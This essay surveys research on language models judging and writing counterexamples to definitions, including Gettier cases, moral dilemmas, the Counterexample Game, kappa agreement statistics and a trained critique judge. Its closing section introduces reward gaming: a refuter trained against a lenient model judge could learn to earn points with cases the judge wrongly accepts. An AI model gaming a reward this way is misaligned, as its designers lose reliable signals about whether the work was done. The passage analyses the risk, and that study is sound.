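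These biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and vanished where it clearly favoured one side, so changes of format are most likely to alter a model's verdict on borderline cases. Huang's remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model record which side it took. Recording models from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers. The decisions also correlated well with the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas, typically at 0.87. This method makes a model's verdict easier to identify, but the verdict may still be wrong.

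Other changes of wording can matter even more. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o about turning a trolley onto a side track to save more people. Asked "Should I pull the lever?", the model said "yes" 14% of the time and mostly refused or hedged, but it said "yes" 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. It also said "yes" every time when the prompt kept "Should I" but described the situation instead of just naming the trolley problem. So the low figure reflected caution about giving advice rather than a moral objection.

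GPT-4o mini almost never answered that one should push a man off a footbridge to save others, but 92% of the time it answered that doing so was permissible. Those answers aren't inconsistent, since an act can be permissible without being what one ought to do. A clearer inconsistency is that GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to the original trolley question fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same version of the model and the same prompt. Oh and Demberg (2025) showed in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can also shift models' moral verdicts. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

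People's verdicts also depend on wording, as their answers to the two questions about Paul and the hospital showed. But the difference between those questions could have led people to use a different sense of "know". Nobody would expect a person's moral opinion to change because the options were lettered instead of numbered.

### Belief and knowledge

Judging a counterexample to a definition of knowledge also requires keeping track of what a character believes and what is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested language models on this with 13,000 questions in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). The final version of the study covered 24 models, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). Models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a belief that a user introduced with "I believe that" when it was false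 than when it was true. They tended to correct the user instead of answering the question.

When the sentence was about someone else, as in "Mary believes that", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%. Gettier cases are about someone else, so this weakness may not matter much for them. But the test is much easier than a Gettier case, because a model can correctly answer that Smith has a true belief and still be wrong about whether he has knowledge.

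### Judging a case or remembering it

Gettier's paper, the trolley problem and Kripke's story about Schmidt appear in many textbooks and lecture notes, usually with the standard verdict. A model trained on this text may be able to repeat the verdict without judging the case. The prompt that Himmelreich was replicating begins "You know the Trolley Problem" and never describes the problem, so a model can answer only from what it learned in training.

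*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test language models on ethics. Of these, 66 used cases fixed in advance, which newer models may have been trained on. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact wording that earlier studies had used with people. This makes the comparison fair, but a model is also most likely to recognise a question in its original wording.

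One way to test for recall is to change a famous case so that the correct verdict changes too. If Gettier's story includes the accountant who tells Smith about the coins, Smith does know, but a model that only recognises the story will probably still say that he doesn't. Changes that shouldn't matter, such as calling him Brown, test whether a model changes its verdict when it shouldn't. Models have sometimes done badly when an edit should change their answer. Small edits that greatly change the meaning of a moral scenario have produced large differences between models' answers and people's, even for Centaur, a model trained on people's responses in psychology experiments.

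Another way to check for recall is to write new cases. GPT-4 assigns more blame to self-driving cars than to human drivers for identical accidents, as people do, and it did so again with a new crash story that was unlikely to be in its training data. This is some evidence that its agreement with people wasn't only recall.

A set of new cases also needs a mixture of correct answers. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* used stories in which someone says something hurtful without realising it, and asked whether the speaker knew. The correct answer was always "no". LLaMA2-70B got a perfect score, which it could have done just by tending to answer that people don't know things. The researchers therefore wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know. A test made up only of Gettier cases would have the same flaw, because the standard verdict is always that the person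 doesn't know.

The fake-barn case would be a good test of whose verdicts a model has learned, because the textbook verdict differs from the one many people give in surveys. If a model gave the textbook verdict on a disguised version of the case, it would be following philosophers' writing more closely than ordinary usage.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against reading too much into a model's success or failure, because it can give correct answers for the wrong reasons or fail because of something unrelated to the ability being tested. GPT-4o's refusals about the lever are a good example of such a failure. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) may provide an example of correct answers given for the wrong reasons, since it found that models can match people's moral judgments while attributing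 different motives to the people involved.

### Whether a model's verdict is evidence

Even if a model passes all these tests and gives the verdict that the character in a new story doesn't know, a sceptic can reply that this shows only how people write about knowledge. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) says that the outputs of language models reflect the distribution of views in their training text. If so, asking a model about a Gettier case is like a rough survey of the literature, in which epistemologists count for far more than everyone else. Agreement among ten models would also be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people, since the models have learned from much of the same text.

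But on views like Weatherson's, how people use a word helps determine what it means. A model that has learned from billions of uses of "know" might then be a good source of evidence about the concept of knowledge, particularly if most of those uses have nothing to do with philosophy. The sceptic could accept this and say the evidence still comes from the people who wrote the text.

Millière and Buckner also reject the argument that language models can only predict text because their initial training taught them to do that. They call this the redescription fallacy. Later training adds other objectives, and how a system learned doesn't fully describe what it can do. A model might therefore apply the concept of knowledge to a new case, but this reasoning doesn't show that any model does.

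*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises a different objection. It argues that thought experiments are meant to show which differences between cases matter, and that researchers who use moral dilemmas to score machines have misunderstood them. This is a fair objection to treating the trolley problem as having a correct answer, but it applies less to counterexamples, because a counterexample refutes an analysis only if the case gets a particular verdict.

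Researchers could treat a model's verdict in a training game as a prediction of what careful people would say, and check a sample of these predictions with surveys. They then wouldn't need to settle whether the verdict is evidence in its own right. They would have to keep checking as the cases changed, because a model that predicts people's verdicts on trolley cases may not predict their verdicts on cases about knowledge.

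### Scoring reasons instead of verdicts

Snoswell and colleagues think that researchers who test models on ethics focus too much on verdicts. All but one of the papers in their survey tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a standard of correctness. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. They argue that reasonable people disagree on many moral questions and that there may be no single right answer to compare a verdict with. They would rather assess how well a model reasons, how consistent it is and whether it can work within different ethical frameworks. They also want tests in which the model has to notice what is morally important, since most existing scenarios come with that already picked out.

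*MOREBENCH* (2025) shows one way to score reasoning. For 1,000 scenarios, experts in moral philosophy wrote and weighted 23,018 criteria, such as whether the reasoning identifies a particular consideration. A language model then checks which criteria a piece of reasoning meets. To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55.

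That neutrality is good in a test of moral reasoning, but it means the score can't show whether a counterexample works. An excellent argument that Smith knows and an excellent argument that he doesn't could both get high marks, though only the second supports Gettier. The case for dropping verdicts is also weaker when nearly everyone agrees on the verdict, as epistemologists do about Smith.

The reasons behind a verdict are still worth checking. Two judges might both deny that Emma knows she has picked a real diamond, one because there are fakes nearby and the other because he thinks nobody can recognise a diamond just by looking. Only the first judge's verdict is evidence that the fakes affect whether she knows.

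## Language models proposing counterexamples and repairing definitions

A language model can write counterexamples as well as judge them, and it can repair the definitions they refute. Drucker and Mahowald, whose study produced the case of the joyless poker professional, had models take turns at both jobs over thousands of rounds. They called this the Counterexample Game. Each run, or chain, starts from a short definition and repeats two steps:

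1. One copy of a model reads the current definition and describes a case meant to refute it.
2. Another copy rewrites the definition to deal with the case.

The chains covered twenty ordinary concepts, including games, friends, experts, lying, cheating, forgiving and knowing. Some chains involved several models and ran for 50 rounds. In others, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for 10 rounds.

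The poker case, which refuted the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun", is a good example of the first step. Suppose the repairer then redefines a game as an activity with agreed rules. Make-believe would be a good next case, since two children pretending to be pirates are playing a game but may not have agreed on any rules. A court hearing would be another, since it has rules but isn't a game.

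Clear cases are harder to find for some concepts. Suppose we define a friend as someone with whom you share affection and a history, and the refuter describes a neighbour you have chatted with happily over the fence for twenty years but never invited in. The definition counts the neighbour as a friend, and readers will disagree about whether that is a mistake. In the milk-carton case, raters disagreed even about what the definition implied.

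### Five people and a model judge

Drucker and Mahowald had five expert raters judge 60 of the counterexamples, each choosing among four labels. A language model judged the same 60. The experts accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, and the model accepted 60%.

Five people each judged the same 60 cases, and we can compare each of their 300 verdicts with the model's verdict on the same case. "Rejects" here includes every label other than a valid counterexample.

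| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Model rejects | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 96 | 204 | 300 |

When the model accepts a counterexample, an individual human rater agrees only 47% of the time (84 of 180 judgments). If training rewarded whatever the model accepted, more than half of the rewards would go to cases that a given expert would reject. The model's rejections are much more reliable, since a rater agrees with them 90% of the time, so it could save people some work by screening out bad cases. They would read 36 cases instead of 60 and lose only 12 of their 96 acceptances, but they would still reject more than half of what they read.

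These percentages are rough because the 180 verdicts cover only 36 cases, and five people's verdicts on the same case aren't independent evidence about the model. The 47% could easily be off by ten points.

### How much agreement that is

The model and the people gave the same answer 192 times out of 300, which is 64%. That sounds respectable until one asks how often they would agree by luck. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the example of two tossed coins, which "agree" about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*꜀ is the rate expected by chance, then:

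κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*꜀) / (1 − *p*꜀)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the table, people accept 32% of the time and the model 60%. By chance, both would accept 0.32 × 0.60 = 19.2% of the time and both would reject 0.68 × 0.40 = 27.2% of the time, for a total chance agreement of 46.4%. The observed agreement is 64.0%, so kappa is (0.640 − 0.464) / (1 − 0.464), or about 0.33.

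Drucker and Mahowald report a kappa of 0.42 between the model and the majority of the five raters. Between pairs of people it ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. A majority of five is easier to agree with than any one of its members because it is steadier, so these figures don't show that the model agrees with people better than they agree with one another. The figure of 0.33 is a fairer comparison, and it falls towards the top of the human range. By this measure the model is about as good a judge as another person would be, though people agreed only weakly with one another.

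Kappa also depends on how often each judge says yes. Kowalska and colleagues describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53 of them. Kappa was only 0.18, because the vets passed nearly every dog and would have agreed on most of them by chance. If the same number of agreements had been spread evenly between passes and failures, kappa would have been 0.77. Kowalska and colleagues therefore advise caution with labels for kappa such as "fair" and "good", whose cut-off points are somewhat arbitrary.

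Unequal acceptance rates also limit how high kappa can go. The model accepted 180 times and the people 96 times, so they had to disagree at least 84 times, and kappa could not have exceeded about 0.48. They actually disagreed 108 times. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the model's leniency, and a stricter model might agree with people much better. But it would have to reject the cases that people rejected, and there is no evidence in the table that it could distinguish those from the 84 cases that both accepted.

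### Finding fault with correct definitions

There is no answer key for the 60 counterexamples, so the model might be right and the people too harsh. A study of technical vocabulary, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026), gives some reason to doubt the models' judgments. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each, either by deleting a phrase or by swapping words for similar ones. They asked models whether each definition was correct.

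Five of the six model versions rejected most definitions, whether correct or not. They caught between about 90% and 96% of the false definitions but accepted only 16% to 38% of the correct ones. The most extreme, GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off, rejected 96.2% of the false definitions and 83.7% of the correct ones, so on an even mixture of the two it would be right about 56% of the time, not much better than chance. Ejaz and colleagues read a sample of its mistaken rejections and found that 86% rested on bad reasons, such as faults that the definition didn't have.

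A judge that accepts too many counterexamples makes the same kind of error, because accepting a counterexample means finding fault with a definition. But the two studies used different tasks, and the tendency isn't universal. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6% of the correct definitions but also 37% of the false ones, often after identifying their flaws.

One of its mistakes, which GPT-5.2 with reasoning also made, was to accept a false definition of standby redundancy. The standard defines the term as the use of spare elements that stay off "until a failure occurs in a primary element", but the false version stopped at "until a failure occurs". In explaining why it accepted this version, GPT-5.2 put the missing words back. It read the definition as if it gave the term's correct meaning. A person might well do the same, and this would be helpful in conversation. But it is a serious fault in a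 judge of counterexamples, because the judge has to apply the definition as written.

### Longer definitions that are no more accurate

Over 50 rounds in the chains with several models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and the share of counterexamples that the model judge accepted fell from 48% to 9%.

The fall is better explained by the refuter failing than by the definitions improving. Better definitions would also make good counterexamples harder to find, but the definitions' accuracy stayed flat. The refuter had to find a counterexample to a paragraph full of conditions and exceptions, and it usually produced a case that the paragraph already dealt with or that didn't show what it was supposed to.

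The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the model did the scoring. In the table, people accepted 47% of the counterexamples the model accepted and 10% of those it rejected. If those rates held in every round, people would have accepted about 28% of the counterexamples at the start and 13% at the end, a smaller decline than the model's scores show. Human ratings of cases from late rounds would show the size of the fall more directly.

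A repairer that accepts an invalid counterexample adds an exception that the definition didn't need, which gives the next refuter more text to misread. According to Drucker and Mahowald, even when the counterexample was good, the repairer often responded with a long list of exceptions instead of a better idea. They suspect that models may treat length as a sign of quality, and suggest trying to correct for this.

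Philosophers' definitions also get longer. Lehrer and Paxson needed four conditions just to define a defeater. But each condition dealt with a case that people could see was a real problem, and each was general rather than an exception for one story.

The content of the definitions was also unstable for some concepts. Drucker and Mahowald broke the definitions into components and tracked these through six chains per concept. Nearly every chain for "forgive" kept the idea of giving up resentment. In the chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not merely know facts, came and went about four times in ten rounds. A quiz champion who has memorised a textbook could prompt a model to add the requirement, and a superb mechanic who can't explain anything could then prompt it to drop it. A model that sees only the latest case could keep alternating between the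 two definitions. Showing it all the earlier cases each time would at least let it detect that it was undoing an earlier repair.

Some concepts were harder than others, whichever chain they appeared in. Drucker and Mahowald offer several explanations. Some concepts may be harder to define. Where a definition changes a lot between rounds, a case that refuted one version may not refute the next. And philosophers have written so much about lying, consent and knowledge that a model may have learned good definitions of them in training. If so, its success with those concepts is weak evidence that it can analyse a new one.

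### Whether the fault lies with the models or the game

Nobody has yet had people play the same game, and Drucker and Mahowald acknowledge that a fair comparison would require it. Philosophers might also produce long, bad definitions after fifty rounds.

The nearest comparison comes from simpler tasks. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to answer questions and then review their answers without new information. When they guessed a film reviewer's score, people reduced their average error by 18% on review, while all five main models' errors grew, by 5% to 29%. On multiple-choice mathematics, people improved from 83% to 88% correct and the models barely changed. Those five models are old, but the paper reports the same pattern in GPT-5.2.

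They explain this by saying that a model rereading its own answer gets no new information about the right one. That can't be the full explanation, since people had no new information either, and a second look can help, as it does when checking a sum. The explanation also applies only partly to the Counterexample Game, where the repairer gets a new counterexample each round, which helps if it is good and makes the repair harder if it is bad.

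Models don't always make a text longer when they revise it. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 research papers ten times each. With randomness turned off, every abstract reached a version that the model left unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. A second model compared versions from ten of these sequences. It chose the last version as the best every time and, on average, gave the last versions the highest scores for clarity and concision. But the prompt had asked for concision, and no one was raising objections. A repairer in the Counterexample Game faces a new objection every round, and the easiest way to answer one is to add a clause.

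This suggests some changes to the game that would be easy to try. The rules could let the repairer reject a counterexample, let the refuter pass, and limit each definition to, say, 30 words. The word limit would rule out a long list of exceptions and force the repairer to look for a condition that handles several cases at once. Models newer than Opus 4.5 might also do better without these changes.

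### Applying a definition to a list of cases

A judge has to apply the definition to a case and also decide whether the concept itself applies. An earlier experiment seems to show that models are very good at applying definitions. In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen gave GPT-4 a definition and a short description of an object, and told it to argue from the definition alone that the object fell under it. The model then had to answer "positive" or "negative". Allen calls this a classification procedure, a term from the philosopher Jennifer Nado. Rudolf Carnap imagined something similar in 1955, with a robot instead of a language model.

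Allen had GPT-4 apply three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman", each to 100 entries from Wikidata, a public database. Half of the entries were things that Wikidata lists under the concept. GPT-4 agreed with the database almost perfectly, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. It disagreed 18 times across the six tests, and Allen blamed the database for 12 of those disagreements. For example, Wikidata listed one brown dwarf as a planet, and GPT-4 rejected it under all three definitions because brown dwarfs aren't planets. Allen was the only person who reviewed the disagreements.

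The high agreement with Wikidata is less reassuring because GPT-4 didn't apply one of the definitions as written. That definition, which astronomers adopted in August 2006, requires a planet to orbit the Sun. Only eight known bodies meet it, so at least 42 of the 50 planets in the sample don't, yet GPT-4 classified 49 of the 50 as planets. It may have read "the Sun" as "its star", or it may have answered from what it already knew about planets. Someone who applied the definition strictly would have agreed with Wikidata much less often.

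The definitions of "woman" raise the same doubt. The dictionary definition is "an adult female human being". The philosopher Sally Haslanger's is, roughly, someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features it takes as evidence of a female role in reproduction. The two conditions are very different, and a short encyclopedia summary of a person seldom mentions subordination. Allen instructed the model to answer "negative" if it lacked information, yet it accepted 48 of the 50 women under each definition. Under Haslanger's, it may have treated women in general as meeting the condition, or it may have used the ordinary meaning of the word.

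Agreement with a database is the wrong test for counterexamples, though it is a reasonable goal for someone who wants to tidy up the database, which is one of the uses Allen has in mind. If we read the 2006 definition as an account of the ordinary concept, the planets around other stars are clear counterexamples to it, and GPT-4 failed to flag at least 41 of them. A model that reads a definition as if it already fit the concept will miss counterexamples for the same reason that GPT-5.2 missed the deleted phrase.

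We could check for this simply by replacing "planet" in the definition and the question with a made-up word such as "blick", and asking whether each object is a blick. The model would then have only the stated conditions to go on. A second copy of the model, without the definition, could say whether each object is a planet. Any object on which the two answers differ is a candidate counterexample, and a person can check whether the conditions or the verdict is wrong. Allen's later *Elenchus* (2026) builds knowledge bases from dialogues between a prover and a skeptic, which is closer in spirit to the Counterexample Game.

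### Causes in a diagram

Philosophers often test definitions of "cause" on neuron diagrams, in which circles stand for events and fixed rules determine whether each circle fires. Applying a definition to these diagrams can be completely mechanical. In one famous diagram, C fires and makes D fire, and D makes E fire. Another circle, A, would have made E fire through B, but C blocks B. Nearly everyone says that C caused E. According to a simple definition, C causes E only if E wouldn't have fired without C. But without C, nothing would have blocked B, and E would have fired anyway, so the definition wrongly implies that C didn't cause E.

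Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, described 25 neuron diagrams in words to ChatGPT, and also tested DeepSeek and Gemini for comparison. The chatbots named the right causes even in some cases that philosophers argue about. To grade the answers, Vervoort and Nikolaev developed a new definition of "cause", which they report fits more of the diagrams than earlier definitions did. They see this as a glimpse of how people and AI might do philosophy together.

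The new definition may be overfitted to the 25 diagrams, so it needs a harder test. Some of the diagrams were variations that Vervoort and Nikolaev made up while working on the definition, and they used their own judgment where the literature gave no answer.

A harder test would be easy to set up, because a computer can generate thousands of new diagrams and work out which circles fire in each. If the definition is exact enough to program, the computer can also list which events are causes under that definition. People or models would then only have to identify which events really are causes, without first agreeing on what the definition implies.

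## Training judges on expert-rated refutations

A language model might become a better judge of counterexamples by learning from ones that experts have rated. The experts in the Counterexample Game rated only 60 cases, too few to teach a model much. But a counterexample is one kind of refutation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has collected expert ratings of well over a thousand refutations of many kinds.

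### Judging an objection without judging the position

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people can often agree about how much an objection damages a position even if they disagree about the position. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amount of well-being is infinite, because adding one happy person to infinitely many doesn't increase the total. We can tell, without knowing whether utilitarianism is true, that this is a good objection if Alice hasn't dealt with it and nearly irrelevant if she was only talking about finite populations.

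Bob could instead describe a trolley case in which utilitarianism recommends something that seems wrong. Cooper and colleagues consider this objection more central but less solid, because it always relies on people's intuitions. Counterexamples to definitions also rely on intuitive verdicts, so they may be among the harder refutations to agree about.

As evidence for the premise, they point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, although both sides often accept that the same arguments are important. But the two sides may still disagree about how strong those arguments are. A utilitarian can regard trolley cases as an important objection and still think it fails.

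### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

By August 2026, the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset contained 560 texts that defend a position, 1,461 critiques of them and 2,140 ratings of the critiques. The topics include philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI. Rating a critique of a short text usually takes 5 to 15 minutes.

Language models wrote many of the critiques. The researchers had their best model judges rate a large batch, then picked mainly from those on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not the judges were right. The dataset therefore contains disproportionately many bad critiques that models rate highly.

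One of the texts gives this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is meant as a counterexample to the view, held by many philosophers, that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what someone ought to do. According to the text, both premises are descriptive, since one is a report of what a person believes and the other is a statement that her beliefs are true.

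The better critique is that the second premise isn't purely descriptive. It implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. A tempting but weaker critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports Aunt Dahlia's opinion, so someone who thinks Bertie has no such duty can accept it, just as an atheist can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in God.

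Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The table shows the average ratings three experts gave these two critiques, and the ratings Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the tempting one.

| Dimension | What it measures | Tempting critique, experts | Tempting critique, Opus 4 | Better critique, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on what the critique attacks | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
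| Strength | How far the critique refutes what it attacks | 0.03 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

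Opus 4 called the tempting critique "excellent". It correctly stated that the first premise only describes a belief, but then claimed that the belief's content implicitly introduces an "ought". Opus 4 is from 2025, and newer models make fewer such mistakes.

This example supports the researchers' premise fairly well. A philosopher who thinks moral conclusions do follow from facts about human nature can still see that Aunt Dahlia's beliefs don't prove it.

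### How the rules would treat a counterexample

The overall rating starts from centrality multiplied by strength, which is meant to be the proportion by which a critique should lower a reader's confidence in the position. Suppose someone argues that a picnic has a 75% chance of being cancelled, because there is a 50% chance of rain and, independently, a 50% chance that the host is ill. Ruling out rain would lower the 75% to 50%, a fall of a third, so an attack on the claim about rain has a centrality of 1/3. A critique that only halves the chance of rain has a strength of 1/2. The product is 1/6, and the chance of cancellation does fall by a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

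A genuine counterexample refutes a definition completely, so one would expect the product to be 1, but two of the rules could lower it. A critique is less central if it shows only that the position fails in some marginal special case, and less strong if a small and obvious change to the position would avoid it. Gettier's coins case might score lower under the second rule, because requiring that knowledge not rest on a falsehood is a fairly obvious repair. These rules make sense for most positions, but for a definition that is supposed to hold in every possible case, someone would have to decide whether the score should measure how much we learn from the counterexample or only whether it works.

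Under another rule, a critique gets a very low score if the position has two equally plausible readings and the critique refutes only one. This rule could have helped the raters of the milk-carton case, since one of them thought the definition was ambiguous, but they would still have had to judge whether both readings were plausible.

### How far the raters agreed

To test the ratings, four people each rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours meeting to discuss their disagreements. They were told to change a rating only because of the arguments, not just because others disagreed.

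Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings with a weighted average of the differences, where 0 means identical ratings. Before the discussion, the raters were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average. Afterwards they were 0.06 to 0.07 away, while GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.17 away. This comparison slightly favors the human raters because their own ratings are part of the average. A fairer comparison uses 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated. Oesterheld's ratings were 0.14 away from Cooper's first ratings, and GPT-5's were 0.21 away.

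Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or because some expected more detail from a critique. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion ended up largely agreeing on how strong the critique was, as the premise predicts. But the researchers collected ratings only of critiques, not of positions, so they can't directly compare agreement on the two. The raters were also a small group, mostly close colleagues, and the researchers accept that other people might have agreed less.

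Three large disagreements remained after the discussion, and one was about an imagined case. The position was that poverty doesn't make anyone less free, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compared a person born without legs to a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so according to the critique it would be odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Three raters gave this critique between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, and Cooper gave it 0.35. They understood the critique in the same way but disagreed about how convincing the example was.

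Disagreements like this were much rarer than differences of interpretation. They would probably be more common in a dataset containing only counterexamples, where every critique depends on a verdict. Drucker and Mahowald's raters agreed only weakly, but they also had no meetings to sort out misreadings, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the kind of argument.

### What the index measures

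LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% tests consistency. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20% is multiple-choice questions about decision theory, such as how to act when someone can predict your choice or when you are dealing with a copy of yourself. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index.

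Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. Even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. The other two tests make up 40% of the index and allow a perfect score, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, so most of the room for improvement is in LMCA and the third test. Cooper and colleagues loosely predict that models will start to reach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

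A judge's ratings can correlate highly with an expert's and still be too lenient for handing out rewards. Suppose a judge always gives a rating halfway between the expert's rating and 1. Its correlation with the expert is perfect, but it gives a worthless critique 0.5. This is harmless if training only compares critiques with one another, but it is a serious problem if every critique above a fixed score earns a reward. The model judge in the Counterexample Game was too lenient in this way.

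The researchers hope that better conceptual reasoning will make AI more useful for reducing AI risks. But williawa (2026) replies in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that current models are safe largely because they are weak in this area.

### Teaching a small model to judge

One way to get a judge is to show a strong model the rating rules and some rated examples. Cooper and colleagues do this to rate new critiques, using the existing rated critiques of the same position as examples, and report that the judge's ratings are fairly accurate. In a game where definitions change every round, however, there would be no rated critiques of the latest definition.

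The alternative is to train the judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers had it rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers could average the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 8 a probability of 75% and 4 a probability of 25%, its rating is 7. This method takes little compute and produces the same answer every time. Experts also only have to provide ratings, which takes them far less time than writing model answers with full reasoning.

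In training, the researchers rewarded probabilities that formed a bell curve around the expert's rating. If they had rewarded only the accuracy of the model's average rating, the model could have matched a middling expert rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9, the ratings for a terrible critique and a superb one. The bell curve also allows for noise in the experts' ratings, because a small error reduces the reward much less than a large one.

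They measured success by how well the model ranked critiques of the same position. When it puts two critiques in the wrong order, its error is the difference between the expert's ratings of them. Preferring the tempting Aunt Dahlia critique to the better one would give an error of nearly 1, while reversing two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 would give an error of only 0.02. The final score is the average error over all pairs and positions. On an earlier version of the dataset, random guessing scored about 0.17.

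The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the trained model did better than the untrained one on the test set each time. It closed about half of the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that reasoned before answering. In one of the five splits, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data. A run of twelve passes lowered it to 0.053, with only 262 critiques instead of 343. If a few hundred ratings can make this much difference, a similar set of rated counterexamples might be affordable.

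Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set included 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model scored 29% of them at 0.9 or above, and the trained model scored none that high. For 42 equally bad critiques written by people, the figures were 10% and zero. The 29% may be higher than for ordinary bad critiques, since the researchers had picked many of these partly because other models overrated them. A judge could also avoid giving scores that high by becoming harsher about everything, but that can't explain the better rankings, because lowering every score equally leaves the order unchanged.

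### What the judge may have learned

Style could explain some of the better rankings. The model-written critiques in LMCA are mostly weak, and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. A judge could therefore rank them well by guessing who wrote each one, without following the arguments.

The researchers checked this by testing the trained model on reworded critiques, and it kept its advantage over the untrained model. Both models gave the reworded critiques almost the same ratings as the originals. Translations into Mandarin gave mixed results at first, and in two of the five divisions the trained model did worse than the untrained one. In the division with the longer run, twelve passes cut the error on the Mandarin versions from 0.098 to 0.055. The model evidently hadn't just memorised phrases, but a paraphrase or translation can preserve other clues, such as a critique's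 length and the number of steps it spells out.

The Aunt Dahlia critiques show why this matters. Both begin with the same sentence, but the better one is more than three times as long, so a judge that just preferred longer critiques would rank them correctly. A harder test would swap the lengths. The tempting critique could be a careful-sounding paragraph about why the first premise contains an "ought", and the better one could be a single sentence saying that, under the second premise, everyone should do what Aunt Dahlia thinks they should. A judge that follows the argument should still prefer the short critique.

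The ratings also depend heavily on Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, most of which have no second rating. A model trained on these ratings learns mainly to predict how Cooper would rate a critique. That may not matter much for Aunt Dahlia, where the experts agree, but in the example about legs the model would learn the verdict that the other three raters rejected. For a judge of counterexamples, it would be safer to have several people rate each case and train on the average, so that a split among them produces a middling score.

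An easy way to test how well the trained judge rates counterexamples would be to have it rate the 60 that Drucker and Mahowald's experts rated. It is harder to know what would happen if another model were trained to write critiques that the judge scores highly. The researchers describe this as a natural next step, which nobody has yet reported trying, and they expect reward gaming to be a major problem.

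## How a reward for counterexamples can be gamed

Reward gaming means earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Suppose a refuter earns a point whenever a judge accepts its counterexample. It can earn points by finding real faults in definitions or by finding cases that the judge wrongly accepts. Training reinforces whatever earns points, so the refuter can learn to do the second without intending to deceive anyone.

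### Scoring without refuting anything

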